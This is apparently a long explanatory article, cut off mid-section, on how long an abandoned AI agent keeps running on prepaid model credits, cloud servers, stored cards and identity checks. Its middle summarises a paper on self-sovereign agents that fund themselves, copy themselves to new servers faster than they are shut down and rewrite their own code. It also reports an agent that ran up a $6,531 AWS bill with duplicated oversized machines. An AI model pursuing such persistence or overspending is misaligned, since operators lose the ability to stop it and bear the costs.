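# Keeping paid model access and cloud accounts alive without a human operator

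## What must stay paid for an AI agent to keep running?

An AI agent is a program that gives a language model a goal and some tools, carries out the actions the model chooses, feeds the results back and repeats. The tools may include a web browser, a command line, an email account or funds. Some agents run for a few minutes while a person watches. Others run around the clock, answering messages and doing scheduled work, and these often rely on one company's model and another company's server, both of which must be paid for.

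An agent's operator is the person or organisation that started it and holds its accounts. If the operator dies, loses interest or loses their passwords, the program keeps running as an abandoned agent until one of its accounts fails. How soon that happens depends on what the operator was supplying, which includes more than money.

### The parts of an agent and their bills

OpenClaw, a program for running a personal agent, shows the usual arrangement. Its central process, the Gateway, can run on a virtual private server, a rented share of a machine in a data centre. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the server holds the agent's state and workspace (roughly, its settings, memory and files), and the operator connects to it from a laptop or phone. If the operator loses the server and has no backup, the agent's memory is lost too.

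The server does little of the work. Akamai, which rents out such machines, describes an OpenClaw installation with no GPU, the kind of chip that normally runs large language models. The machine is "just running a process", and the model provider does the heavy work. The process calls the model through the provider's API (application programming interface), which lets one program use another company's service. Each call carries an API key, a secret string that identifies the account to charge. The agent needs both the server and a valid key. If someone revokes the key, the process keeps running but has no model to choose its next action. Deleting the server leaves the key valid, but no program remains to send it.

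An agent also depends on several things that don't cost much. An agent with its own website or email address needs a domain name. Many agents need a chat channel. freeCodeCamp's OpenClaw tutorial has the user connect a service such as Telegram or Discord, and warns that the agent must then stay online consistently. The accounts behind the agent usually need a phone number, because banks send one-time codes to it. They also need an email inbox, because hosts and model providers send their warnings there. An operator who loses the inbox will miss every later warning about the server, the card and the domain.

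Some companies sell the main parts together. Anthropic's *Pricing*, the list of charges for the Claude models, gives the price of a "managed agent" as the normal rate for model use plus $0.08 for each hour the agent actively runs. The hourly charges for an agent that never paused would total $57.60 over 30 days. The operator doesn't need a separate hosting account, but trouble with the single account stops both the program and the model.

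### An example agent

A hypothetical agent that spends $10 a day on model calls and $20 a month on a server would cost $320 over 30 days, or about $10.67 a day. Actual costs vary widely between agents.

Providers charge by the token, a fragment of text that is often a short word or part of a longer one. In November 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5, a mid-priced model, cost $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million tokens written. The example agent's daily $10 would cover 2.5 million tokens of reading and half a million of writing. Claude Opus 5.5 costs twice as much per token and Claude Fable 5.2 four times as much, so the same $10 buys half or a quarter as many tokens. Agents tend to send the same long history to the model again and again, and Anthropic discounts text that its servers have recently processed. An agent built to use this discount can make its budget last much longer, because rereading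 that text on Sonnet 5.5 costs $0.10 per million tokens instead of $2.

At $10 a day, the example agent is fairly busy, closer to a programmer's assistant than to something that sorts one person's email. Anthropic reports that Claude Code, its programming agent, costs companies an average of about $13 per developer per active day. DreamHost's *How To Self-Host OpenClaw on a VPS* puts the model calls of a personal agent at $5 to $15 a month. The example agent spends 20 to 60 times that, though DreamHost sells the hosting and has a reason to make running an agent look cheap.

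The server accounts for only a sixteenth of the example agent's costs, and the agent stops without it all the same.

### Four things the operator supplies

To keep these bills paid, the operator supplies money, a working payment method, a verified identity, and answers to the providers' messages. Most operators think about the money but supply the rest without much noticing, when they approve a payment on their phone or reply to an email from the host.

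One type of agent needs little besides money to keep running. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) imagines agents that outlive their owners on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many independent computers maintain and no single company can switch off. In this design, an agent freezes when its wallet is empty, and anyone can revive it by adding money, even decades later. The paper is speculative design, set partly in 2035, though it builds on some existing experiments. An agent on ordinary commercial accounts is less secure, because it can stop running even with plenty of money left.

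Most customers of the Claude API pay in advance. Anthropic's *How do I pay for my Claude API usage?* states that once the credits run out, the customer can make no more calls until someone adds more. Unused credits also expire after a year. OpenAI returns a specific error for an empty balance and warns developers that retrying will not restore access. OpenAI also lets customers cap their monthly spending. An agent that reaches an enforced cap stops, even if there is credit in the account, until the next month begins or someone raises the limit.

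An agent needs **a working payment method**, because a payment can fail even when the money is there. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud business, cards commonly fail because they have expired, the name or address doesn't match the bank's records, the payment exceeds a limit, or the bank wants the cardholder to confirm it. Confirmation may require a code sent by text message, an approval in the bank's app or a fingerprint. Banks send the codes only to the registered card owner, according to AWS's *Managing your payment verifications*, so the payment fails if that person doesn't respond. The agent may not be able to add a new card either. At Anthropic, that takes someone who can log in to the account with an administrator's or billing role, and the API key on the agent's server doesn't allow this.

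Providers use different error codes for these failures. Anthropic's *Claude API errors* lists 401 for a problem with the key, such as expiry or revocation; 402 for a problem with billing or payment; and 403 for a key that lacks permission for the request. Key and billing problems can occur independently, so a valid key may belong to an account that cannot pay.

**A verified identity.** Providers sometimes want proof that a real person or a registered business stands behind an account. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* calls for a physical, government-issued photo ID "in hand" and possibly a live selfie. Requests can come when a customer wants certain capabilities or during routine checks. The consequences differ a good deal between companies. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* calls for much the same evidence, but customers whom OpenAI does not approve keep their existing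 access, so an agent already running on an older model might not be affected.

Hosting can be harsher. *AWS deleted my 10-year account and all data without warning* (Boudih, 2025) describes how AWS terminated the author's account after the company that had paid his bills of about $200 a month for almost a year disappeared. On July 10, 2025, AWS asked for verification within five days, but the form expired before Boudih completed it. When he received a new form, he sent his ID and a utility bill. AWS called the document unreadable and terminated the account on July 23. Boudih had his own card on file throughout, but by his account AWS wanted the missing company to verify itself and would not switch the billing to his card. AWS denies any error. In a statement in Windows Central's *AWS Data Crisis* (2025), it said that it had given advance warning and had suspended the account under its standard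 protocols for accounts that fail a required verification.

AWS and Boudih disagree about who was at fault, but neither disputes that verification was the stated reason. There was also a card that AWS could have charged. AWS restored the account in early August, after an employee took up the case. Boudih was alive, had his documents and complained loudly for weeks, whereas an abandoned agent has nobody to supply documents or complain on its behalf.

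**Answers to messages.** A verified customer who can pay the bills can still lose service by not answering messages. If someone reports abuse coming from a customer's server, AWS notifies the customer and may block the server or suspend the account if it gets no response within 24 hours. The customer has to respond even if the report is mistaken. AWS also tells customers whose suspended accounts have no unpaid charges to check their email, including the spam folder, for a request for more information.

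An agent can also lose a domain it has paid for. After a registration, the registrar (the company that sold the domain) asks the owner to confirm their contact details. According to the *FAQs* of ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, an owner who doesn't respond within 15 days will likely have the domain suspended or even cancelled, though they have usually paid for a full year by then. Older domains are at risk too. The registrar No-IP checks again whenever it has reason to believe the details are invalid, according to its *Verifying Domain Contact Information*. An agent that only calls a model and writes files would keep running without its domain, but one that takes orders through a website, or receives its account notices at an address on that domain, might not keep running for long.

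### If the agent pays its own way

An agent that earned money could, in principle, take over some of this from its operator. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, set out how far that could go. They define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that sustains its own operation by acquiring and allocating resources, and that plans and acts without needing ongoing human participation. They see this as the end of a scale with four levels:

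- **Level 1, tool-assisted.** The agent can browse the web, run code and call other services, but a human sponsor supplies the accounts, the computing and the means of payment. Anyone who stops the process or revokes the credentials ends it.
- **Level 2, economically self-sustained.** The agent holds and spends its own funds, for example from a cryptocurrency wallet, and expects to earn at least what it costs to run. It still depends on one particular host.
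- **Level 3, replication-persistent.** The agent can rent new servers, copy its keys and memory to them and resume work there. This keeps it going when new copies start faster than others shut them down, which the paper writes as $\lambda_{\text{spawn}} > \lambda_{\text{takedown}}$.
- **Level 4, fully self-sovereign.** The agent also revises its own strategies, tools and code, tests the changes and undoes the bad ones, so that it can cope when a platform changes its rules or a source of income dries up.

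The example agent is at Level 1, and Qu and colleagues think most current agents are too. To keep running, an abandoned agent has to reach Level 2 before the operator's last payment runs out.

The paper gives a break-even condition for Level 2:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] \geq C_{\text{inf}} + C_{\text{cloud}} + C_{\text{tool}} + C_{\text{tx}} + C_{\text{retry}}$$

Everything in it refers to the same period, which can be a day, a week or, for the example agent, 30 days.

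- $\mathbb{E}[R]$ is expected revenue: what the agent would take in on average, counting good periods and bad ones.
- $C_{\text{inf}}$ is inference, the cost of running the model. For the example agent this is $300.
- $C_{\text{cloud}}$ is the server and storage, here $20.
- $C_{\text{tool}}$ covers outside tools and paid services. Web search through the Claude API costs $10 per 1,000 searches, so an agent that made 100 searches a day would add $30.
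- $C_{\text{tx}}$ is the fees on cryptocurrency transactions. An agent that pays only by card has none.
- $C_{\text{retry}}$ is the waste from failures and repeated attempts. Anthropic does not charge for requests that fail, but it does charge for the successful calls in a job that comes out wrong. If the agent had to redo a tenth of its work, that would be another $30.

(The paper mentions model APIs under tools as well as model calls under inference. A rented model's bill belongs in one or the other, or the sum counts it twice.)

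The example agent's basic target is $320, or $380 with the searches and the repeated work. Qu and colleagues argue that an agent could reach such a target with one narrow line of profitable work, even with interruptions, and need not be good at business in general. They concede that evidence of agents supporting themselves over long periods is limited so far.

An agent that covers its costs on average can still fail, because bills fall due on particular days. Earning $640 one month and nothing the next would cover costs of $320 a month on average, but the agent fails if the month without income comes first. It needs a reserve as well as a margin, and Qu and colleagues include a reserve in their description of how the agent would manage its funds.

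The larger problem is that the formula counts only money. Qu and colleagues identify a "choke point" at Level 2: a funded agent still runs on a particular host or through an account that requires an identity, so shutting down that instance disables the agent whatever its balance. With $10,000 in a wallet, the example agent could run for more than two and a half years at present prices, but it could also be shut down tomorrow because an abuse notice went to the inbox of someone who has died. The money may also be in the wrong form, since a model provider that takes only cards cannot be paid from a cryptocurrency wallet. Qu and colleagues expect self-funding agents to rely on services that accept cryptocurrency, and expect copying at Level 3 to remove the dependence on any one host, though some host must still accept the agent as a customer.

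An agent can avoid needing an API key or an account with a model provider by running its own copy of an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anybody can download. But it still needs a machine to run on, and a sizeable model needs a much more powerful one than a $20 server. The operator then pays a hosting company for inference instead of a model provider, and somebody still has to supply a card, pass identity checks and answer emails.

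## How long do prepaid credits and auto-reload keep a model key working?

Model calls account for $300 of the example agent's $320 monthly bill, and OpenAI and Anthropic both ask most customers to prepay for them. After the operator disappears, the API key works until the credits run out or expire, unless auto-reload keeps adding more by charging a stored card. Depending on the operator's last purchase and billing settings, the key could last two days, a year, or much longer if the card can still be charged.

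### Buying credits and drawing them down

New OpenAI API accounts are prepaid. According to OpenAI's *Setting up and managing prepaid API billing*, the customer enters payment details and buys at least $5 of credits, which API use then draws down. Anthropic's billing is similar. Subscribers to some Claude plans also get monthly API credits, which Anthropic's *How can I get higher rate limits on the Claude API?* lists as up to $500 for a Team plan. That would more than cover the example agent's costs, but these credits expire at the end of each billing cycle, so the agent would still depend on someone paying for the subscription.

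OpenAI and Anthropic both offer auto-reload, a setting that buys more credits when the balance gets low. The customer chooses the balance that triggers a purchase and the balance to restore. OpenAI turns the setting on by default when a customer first buys credits, so an operator who clicked quickly through setup may have unintentionally given the agent a continuing source of money. Anthropic's customers have to turn it on themselves. Under Anthropic's *Supplemental Credit Terms* (2024), doing so authorises recurring charges with no end date until the customer opts out, which a customer who has died can't do.

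OpenAI lets customers limit how much auto-reload can buy in a month. If the example agent's operator had set this limit at $200, the agent could make model calls for about 20 days each month and would then stop for about ten. It should start working again when the new month begins, provided its program is still running and retrying its calls.

OpenAI and Anthropic also limit monthly use, but the example agent uses too little to reach the limits. OpenAI's *Rate limits* lists a limit of $500 a month for customers who have bought as little as $5 of credits in total. Anthropic's *Rate limits* lists the same limit for its Start tier, though a new account may begin on an Evaluation tier with lower limits.

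When the balance reaches zero, OpenAI answers each request with error 429 and the code `credit_balance_exhausted`. It also returns 429 when requests arrive too fast, in which case the program should wait and try again. A program that checks only the number could keep retrying an empty account indefinitely. Anthropic uses a separate code for billing problems, and Claude Code users may see the message "Credit balance is too low".

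Calls don't always stop as soon as the credits run out. OpenAI warns that some may still go through, which leaves a negative balance that it deducts from the next purchase. This results from a processing delay, so an agent can't rely on it as a grace period.

### When unused credits expire

Anthropic's credits expire one calendar year after the company confirms the purchase, and it does not extend them. OpenAI's also last a year and cannot be extended, but credits bought in Japan after November 13, 2026 last only 180 days. In August 2026, OpenAI stated the one-year limit for all customers and described purchased credits as non-refundable. It now lists some exceptions to the no-refund rule, such as a confirmed billing error or an account it restricted by mistake, but the customer has to contact support to request a refund.

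If an operator buys $B$ dollars of credits at once, the agent spends $s$ dollars a day, and the credits last $T$ days, then the key works for

$$\text{runway} = \min\left(\frac{B}{s},\ T\right) \text{ days.}$$

With a balance of $600 and no auto-reload, the example agent runs for 60 days. The credits would expire before then only if they were already old when the operator disappeared.

Credits worth $5,000 would last the agent 500 days, but they expire after 365. By then the agent would have spent $3,650, and the remaining $1,350 would be lost. For an OpenAI customer in Japan under the new rule, the agent would stop after 180 days with $3,200 unspent. Without auto-reload, an operator cannot fund an agent at either company more than a year ahead.

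The operator might not be able to buy $5,000 of credits at once anyway. OpenAI limits an account's balance based on the customer's usage and payment history. In October 2025, according to its *Rate limits*, Anthropic capped single purchases by tier, with caps ranging from $100 to $5,000 and only the highest standard tier allowing $5,000. Anthropic has since replaced that tier system.

An agent that spends slowly loses more of its credit to expiry. A personal agent that spends $10 a month on model calls would need five years to use up $600, so it would use $120 in the first year and lose the other $480. Spending less therefore doesn't always keep an agent running longer. If the example agent cut its spending to $5 a day, a $600 balance would last 120 days instead of 60, but a $5,000 balance would still last only a year, and more of it would expire unused.

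Customers don't always know that their credits will expire. In *$1,060 in Prepaid API Credits Expired Without a Single Notification*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a business owner describes making five purchases over a year, then finding a zero balance. By this one user's account, OpenAI sent no warning, and support said it did not guarantee reminders. The user found the expiry dates only under a tab called "Credit Grants", which sounded like a place for free credits. Another forum member replied with a screenshot of a note that had been on the site for more than two years.

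The example agent would have spent $1,060 in 106 days, so it would not have lost money to expiry. How customers get expired credits back matters more for an abandoned agent, because someone has to notice the loss and argue about it. The same user found a developer who reported in December 2024 that OpenAI had restored about $500 after first refusing, and another who reported getting $2,500 back.

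Anthropic has sent warnings in at least some cases. In August 2025 maytc, in *Tell HN*, a post on the forum Hacker News, quoted a notice from Anthropic that gave the date on which an organisation's credits would expire and recommended auto-reload "to ensure uninterrupted service". Auto-reload doesn't save the old credits. When they expire, the balance drops below the trigger, and the stored card should then buy new ones. (Several commenters put the expiry rule down to accounting, since a company carries unused credits on its books as a liability.)

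### When auto-reload fails

With auto-reload and a working card, the key has no fixed limit on how long it lasts. The example agent could run for years on the card of someone who has forgotten about it. But eventually a charge will fail, perhaps because the card has expired or the bank has closed the account.

If an automatic purchase fails at OpenAI, the company emails the customer and the agent keeps running on whatever credit is left. Anthropic's payment guide gives no separate rule for a failed automatic purchase, but an empty balance stops all calls there too, so the agent should also run until its credit is gone unless a later charge succeeds. Black Forest Labs also sells model access through prepaid credits, and failed charges there can switch off auto top-up, according to its guide *How do I set up auto top-up?*. Somebody would then have to turn it back on, even if the card was working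 again.

Suppose the example agent's operator has set auto-reload to trigger at $20 and restore the balance to $100. Each purchase adds $80, which pays for eight days of model calls. If a purchase fails, the remaining $20 lasts two more days.

The agent stops between two and ten days after the card does, depending on when the card fails between reloads. If the bank cancels the card just after a successful charge, the agent runs for eight days until the next attempt and two days after it. If the operator had set the trigger at $300, the agent would have had 30 days of calls left after a failed charge. That would cover an operator's three-week hospital stay, but if the operator never came back, the agent would still stop when the credits ran out.

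OpenAI's email gives the customer a chance to fix the card while the account still has credit. If nobody reads it, the agent stops on the same day it would have without the email. An agent with access to the operator's inbox might read the message, but its API key would not let it replace the card.

Receipts in the operator's inbox could also lead someone to the agent. Anthropic emails one for every purchase, including automatic ones, according to its *Understanding your Claude API invoices*. One purchase every eight days would produce about 45 receipts a year, and a relative sorting through the operator's email might well wonder what they were for.

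OpenAI's *Canceling API pay-as-you-go service* says that cancelling a prepaid plan turns off auto-reload but leaves the remaining credits usable. An agent with $600 in its account could therefore run for another 60 days after the relative thought they had shut it off. Disputing the charges with the bank could stop the agent sooner, because OpenAI removes credits equal to any disputed payment. Closing an Anthropic account eliminates any remaining credits.

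### Customers who pay afterwards

Some customers have no prepaid balance to run out. OpenAI's *API billing and invoice timing* says that Enterprise customers normally receive a bill for each calendar month, typically within two weeks of its end, and that their contracts set the payment terms. Some smaller customers also pay after use, through automatic card charges. Anthropic invoices organisations that have arranged this with its sales team.

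An agent on an Enterprise account could run for weeks before anyone noticed a missing payment. If its operator disappeared on January 1, the January invoice might not arrive until mid-February. By then the example agent would have used $450 of model calls, and the payment period would have only just started. But Enterprise customers tend to be companies, which don't usually vanish when one employee leaves. More likely, the accounts department would keep paying for the agent as part of a much larger bill because nobody knows the agent is still running.

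Paying afterwards is also becoming less common among smaller customers. Google is moving developers' accounts from payment after use to prepayment, according to *Billing*, its guide to paying for the Gemini models. To avoid an interruption, a customer has to switch and buy at least $10 of credits before the date in a notice sent to the account. An abandoned agent with a valid card and no debts could still stop because nobody made the switch.

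Switching to prepayment can cause trouble even for a customer who is paying attention. In August 2026, a company using OpenAI's API reported in *API Usage is disabled despite positive credits* that its unpaid July invoice had become a negative balance when it switched. The company said it followed advice from OpenAI's support staff and bought enough credits to bring the balance above zero, but its access stayed off and it was still waiting for support to fix the problem.

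### A reseller with different rules

OpenRouter resells access to many companies' models through a single account. It also uses prepaid credits and offers auto-reload, but it only reserves the right to expire unused credits after a year, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic state that theirs will expire. The example agent's $5,000 might therefore last the full 500 days. The operator would pay a 5.5% fee on the purchase, or $275, which is less than the $1,350 that would expire at Anthropic. But OpenRouter could enforce the one-year limit, so an operator planning for their own absence couldn't count on the extra 135 days.

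OpenRouter also lets a program look up its remaining credits through the API. An agent could use this to work out how many days its credits would last, then move to a cheaper model or do less work. It could also switch to one of OpenRouter's free models when credits ran low, but these have low daily request limits, and OpenRouter describes them as usually unsuitable for production use. An agent that checks a mailbox a few times a day might manage on a free model, but the example agent would have to give up most of its work.

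Google also has a free tier, but an agent with an empty prepaid account does not switch to it automatically. Every key on the billing account stops working at once, and someone has to disable billing on the project before the project can return to free use. On OpenRouter, the operator could program the agent in advance to switch to a free model.

OpenRouter accepts payment by card or in USDC, a stablecoin. An agent with its own funds might be able to top up its balance in USDC, if it could complete the payment without its operator.

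## What happens when the stored card expires or a cloud bill goes unpaid?

Auto-reload works only while the bank accepts charges to the stored card, and an operator may well pay for the server with the same card. An abandoned agent can often keep running past the card's expiry date, because banks and card networks send replacement card details to merchants without involving the cardholder. Once the bank refuses payment for good, how long the agent lasts depends mainly on how much model credit it has left and how long its hosting company tolerates an unpaid bill.

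### Why a card can keep paying after it expires

A merchant that saves a customer's card keeps the number and expiry date for later charges. A replacement card has a new expiry date and sometimes a new number, so the saved details go out of date. Visa and Mastercard each run an updater service to correct them. Mastercard's *FAQ & Support* describes a worldwide database of card numbers and expiry dates, which registered merchants use to update their billing records. Visa set out the steps of its own service in a 2016 fact sheet for merchants:

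1. The customer's bank sends Visa the new details within two business days of the change.
2. A few days before charging its regular customers, the merchant sends their stored card numbers to Visa through its own bank.
3. Visa returns any new numbers and expiry dates.
4. The merchant updates its records within five days and uses the new details for future charges.

The operator does nothing at any stage, so auto-reload can carry on from one card to the next.

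Some merchants instead store a network token, which the card network issues, with the bank's approval, as a substitute for the card number. When the bank replaces the card, it tells the network, and the network notifies the payment processor (the company that handles the merchant's card payments), according to PayPal's *How Network Tokens Work*. The merchant doesn't have to send a list of cards to check for changes. Stripe's *Token provision 101* adds that this works whether the card was replaced because it expired or because it was reported lost.

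Stripe's *How cards work* reports that Stripe can automatically update the stored details of most US-issued cards from the four big American networks, but that support varies in other countries. Merchants can't tell in advance which cards the service covers, so an operator can't rely on it to keep an agent running during a long absence.

First National Bank Alaska's *How do I opt out of the Automatic Billing Updater service?* says that merchants receive the new card details when the customer activates the replacement card. If the operator has died and the card sits unopened in the mailbox, merchants still have the old details. Even then, some banks temporarily approve regular payments on outdated details before eventually refusing them, according to TabaPay's *Upcoming Billing Change*, a payment processor's notice to its merchants.

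### Refusals that new card details cannot fix

The updater services can also end an agent's payments. Visa uses its service to tell merchants when a bank has closed an account, or when they should contact the cardholder for instructions. At the payment processor Cybersource, a closed-account result cancels the customer's subscription and stops all recurring charges, according to its *Response Codes and Reason Codes*. Tokens don't prevent this, because the system deletes every token linked to a card when the customer's contract with the bank ends, according to Gr4vy's *Network token lifecycle management*.

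An empty bank account is less final. If the operator's salary or pension still arrives, a charge that fails on the 28th may succeed when the merchant retries it on the 1st.

Fraud blocks and approval requests are harder to get past without the operator. A bank that suspects fraud may refuse a charge until it hears from the customer. Approval requests are especially likely in places such as Europe and India.

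### How merchants respond to a declined charge

A merchant usually retries a failed payment before it cancels a subscription. According to Stripe's *Automate payment retries*, the default for new merchants is up to eight retries within two weeks, and a merchant can set a period from one week to two months. Stripe uses an AI model to choose the times, because timing can affect whether a payment succeeds. In some countries, for example, debit card payments are slightly more likely to succeed at 12:01 am. Paddle, another processor, told its merchants that it retries up to seven times over 30 days and then cancels the subscription.

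Stripe doesn't retry every type of declined payment. If the bank reports a lost or stolen card, a very high fraud risk or a need for the cardholder's approval, Stripe keeps scheduling attempts but doesn't make them until it finds a new payment method. Payment may still go through after a card is lost, because Visa's updater can supply the new number. If the bank needs the cardholder's approval and nobody gives it, the retry period runs out.

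When a payment fails, Stripe's settings let the merchant cancel the subscription, pause it, mark it unpaid, or leave it past due and continue issuing invoices. A lenient merchant might therefore keep serving an abandoned agent for some time.

A second card gives the agent another way to pay if the first is declined. AWS's *Why was my credit card declined* explains that AWS charges the next card in the customer's payment profile if the default card fails. Google Cloud and the hosting company DigitalOcean also try a backup card. But a second card on the same bank account would probably fail along with the first.

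### From an unpaid bill to deleted data

Server companies often bill after use, so they are owed money as soon as a charge fails. They generally send emails first, then stop the machines, and finally delete the data. The large companies rarely publish exactly how long the early stages last.

AWS's *Making payments* (2025) says that AWS charges the default payment method at the beginning of each month. Under its customer agreement, AWS may charge interest of 1.5% a month on late payments and may suspend a customer who has not paid as soon as it gives notice. The customer then has 30 days to pay before AWS closes the account. After another 60 days, AWS makes the closure permanent and deletes the account's contents. The 30-day and 60-day periods come from a support page that AWS updated in March 2026, but *Understanding unexpected charges* still gives customers 90 days after closure to sign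 in and pay.

Microsoft Azure has more named stages. *Azure subscription states* lists "past due", when everything still works, then "warned", when the customer's machines go offline but remain recoverable. In the "disabled" stage, Azure releases the machines and makes the storage read-only. This stage lasts 1 to 90 days, depending on the subscription type, before permanent deletion. For pay-as-you-go customers, *Resolve past due balance for your pay-as-you-go Azure subscription* gives 90 days between the end of service and the deletion of data.

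Google Cloud's *Resolve Cloud Billing issues* warns that Google may stop a customer's services when a payment fails, and may permanently remove machines if the account stays invalid for "a protracted period". It doesn't say how long that is. The title of one thread on Google's developer forum, *My VM was deleted by system due to delay payment about 30days*, suggests that a month can be enough. A long-standing customer in the thread said that everything was still there after several earlier suspensions.

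Small hosts can be much quicker and much more exact. Time4VPS's *How do you handle delayed payments?* counts the whole sequence in days.

| Host | After a failed or missed payment | Machine stops | Data deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | AWS may try other cards on file | On suspension, with no fixed number of days | 90 days after suspension: AWS closes the account at 30 days and deletes its contents 60 days later |
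| Google Cloud | Google charges a backup card, if there is one | On suspension, with no fixed number of days | After a "protracted period" of unstated length |
| Microsoft Azure | Microsoft emails the customer; machines keep running while the account is past due | At the "warned" stage, with no fixed number of days | After 1 to 90 days in the "disabled" stage; 90 days after service ends for pay-as-you-go customers |
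| Time4VPS | Host adds a €1 late fee 2 days after the due date | 1 day after the due date | Host terminates the server at 3 days and deletes it beyond recovery at 7 |

Time4VPS sends its invoices 15 days before the due date, so a customer has just over two weeks to pay before it suspends the server. LumaDock, another small host, also suspends a server one day after the due date and keeps its data for five more days.

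Some large clouds publish a stopping date. Alibaba Cloud gives pay-as-you-go customers a 15-day grace period, then stops all their running machines. In March 2026, DigitalOcean's documentation mentioned a 14-day limit on suspension, but by May its *Late Payments* stated that the company publishes no fixed timelines and that the pace depends on the account.

Fraud is probably one reason for this vagueness, since a guaranteed grace period would give dishonest customers a known amount of free computing. According to Hetzner's *Payment Overview* (2025), the German host decides case by case when to lock a late customer's servers, and reacts faster with new accounts to prevent abuse and fraud. An abandoned agent might therefore last longer on an account with years of paid bills than on one opened last month.

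Hetzner also lets other people add credit to a customer's account by bank transfer. A friend who knew the operator's customer number could keep the server running without logging in.

Paying an overdue bill doesn't always bring an agent back online. Time4VPS restarts a suspended server automatically after payment, but DigitalOcean customers must turn theirs back on themselves, and Google Cloud warns that some machines may need a manual restart. Most Azure services resume automatically, though Microsoft says reactivation can take up to 24 hours. One company missed its payments because an employee had left, and its apps were still down after it paid the overdue bills, according to a March post on Microsoft's support forum (Shah, 2026).

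An agent's backups may outlast its server if another company stores them. The storage company Wasabi keeps an unpaid account fully active for 30 days, stops uploads on day 31, ends all access on day 61 and begins deletion on day 90, according to its *Pay-Go Delinquency Timing*. Somebody would still have to know about the backup and set the agent up again elsewhere.

### An agent that ran up a bill of $6,531

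An agent can also cause its own payment problem by spending too much. In May 2026 an operator called JertLinc gave an agent access to AWS and asked it to index DN42, a network on which hobbyists practise running internet infrastructure. Lan Tian (2026) describes the incident from the hobbyists' side in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*. On May 9 the agent asked DN42's administrators to register it, and said that the AWS key its operator had provided would expire the following week. The operator had set no limit on the agent's spending.

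The agent decided that it needed to scan the network at 20 gigabits per second. According to InfoQ (2026), it chose five machines with 48 virtual processors each, plus load balancers to share out the traffic, although most DN42 members use small rented servers. It then applied its setup template again and again, which duplicated the machines. Cross (2026), in *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network*, attributes most of the cost to these repeated deployments, which followed errors, and estimates that a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done the job. (Cross mistakenly names Lan Tian as the operator.)

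JertLinc noticed after about a day, when AWS charged the card $6,531.30. AWS normally bills monthly, but its agreement lets it bill sooner if it suspects fraud or doubts the customer will pay, which may explain the early charge. The operator shut the agent down and asked the DN42 community for donations. AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894.

The original bill would have paid for the example agent's $20 server for 27 years. JertLinc was around to stop the spending and negotiate. If the agent had been abandoned, the duplicates might have kept running until AWS suspended the account, and nobody would have asked for a reduction. A bill that size could also use up the card's credit limit. If the same card paid for model credits, the next auto-reload would then fail, even though the agent owed the model provider nothing.

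### Which stops first, the model key or the server?

Suppose the example agent's operator has disappeared and one card pays for both the model and the AWS server. Auto-reload still has a $20 trigger and a $100 target, and it last succeeded on the morning of February 26, 2027. Two days later, the bank closes the operator's account.

- **March 1.** AWS tries to collect $20 for February, and the bank refuses. The agent has $70 of model credit left and works normally.
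- **March 6.** The credit falls to $20. Auto-reload tries to buy more, and the bank refuses again.
- **March 8.** The credit runs out. The program is still running on the server, but its model calls fail.
- **March 15.** AWS suspends the account, and the program stops. (AWS sets no fixed date for this, so the two-week wait is an assumption.)
- **April 14.** AWS closes the account, 30 days after suspending it.
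- **June 13.** The closure becomes permanent, and AWS deletes the agent's files.

The model key stops working a week before the server does. If a relative bought credits during that week, the agent could resume work as soon as it retried a call. After March 15, the relative would also have to pay the AWS bill, and after June 13, they would need a backup.

On Time4VPS, with the server bill due on March 1, the order reverses and the server stops first. The host suspends the server on March 2, when the agent still has $60 of model credit, terminates it on March 4, and permanently deletes it on March 8, the day the credit would have run out. With Alibaba Cloud's 15-day grace period, the server would run until about March 16, so the key would stop first again.

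The March 1 server bill was badly timed, since the card had failed only the day before. With these auto-reload settings, the key keeps working for six days on average after the card fails, and for ten at most, but a monthly server bill may not fall due for several weeks. If the card is equally likely to fail on any day of a 30-day month, there is about one chance in six that a host that suspends the server one day after a missed payment will stop the agent before the key does. This happens only when the bill falls due within about five days of the card failing. If the host waits at least ten days after a missed payment, the key always stops first.

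With a large prepaid balance, the server stops before model access does. If the agent had $600 of credit on March 1, its key would work until April 30, but AWS would still suspend the server on March 15, with $460 unspent. In this example, the server stops first whenever the March 1 balance is above $140, the cost of 14 days of model calls. Credit beyond that amount doesn't keep the agent running longer unless the operator also arranges for someone to pay for the server.

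An agent that rents both its server and its model from Google could lose both at once. Google bills for the server after use, while the Gemini model credits can be prepaid. If the server payment fails and Google suspends the billing account, it also stops the prepaid model service, however much credit remains. A declined $20 server payment could therefore cut the agent off from $600 of prepaid model credit.

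## Which identity checks need a living person, and when do they arise?

An identity check can also leave prepaid credit unusable. Suppose the example agent has $600 of credit when its operator disappears, and Anthropic suspends the account ten days later because nobody has answered a request for ID. The agent would stop running with $500 unspent.

The simplest identity checks need only a working card or somebody who can read a text message, while the strictest need the account holder to be present with a passport and a camera. Providers often run these checks when a customer opens an account or asks for something new, so an agent that keeps doing the same work on the same account may go a long time without one. But Anthropic also checks existing customers, and a single unanswered verification request could stop the agent.

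### Opening an account

A new AWS customer gives an email address, contact details, a payment card and a billing address, then enters a code that AWS sends to their phone. AWS usually activates the account within minutes, though activation can take up to a day. The standard steps don't include a photo ID.

AWS's checks tie the account to things that a particular person normally has. AWS places a small hold on the card, and the billing address must match the bank's records. The phone must be able to receive calls and text messages, because AWS uses the number to verify the customer's identity and confirm who owns the account. Customers in India must also enter the card's security code and pay 2 rupees, which AWS refunds, and their bank may require a one-time password.

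An abandoned agent with a working AWS account doesn't have to repeat any of this. It would need a new account if AWS closed the old one, and by then it might have no working card or phone number to offer. (Some newer services let an agent sign up through an identity that a human has already established with Stripe, but the human has to come first.)

Another person can sometimes complete a check for the operator. Anyone who has the phone can receive a phone code, so a colleague who answers a company's shared number could complete that step. AWS advises businesses to register accounts under a group email address, such as one for the whole IT team, so that they keep access when an employee leaves. If the operator followed this advice, somebody is more likely to read AWS's warnings.

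Getting through sign-up doesn't rule out a stricter check later. Boudih's account was ten years old when AWS asked him for verification.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

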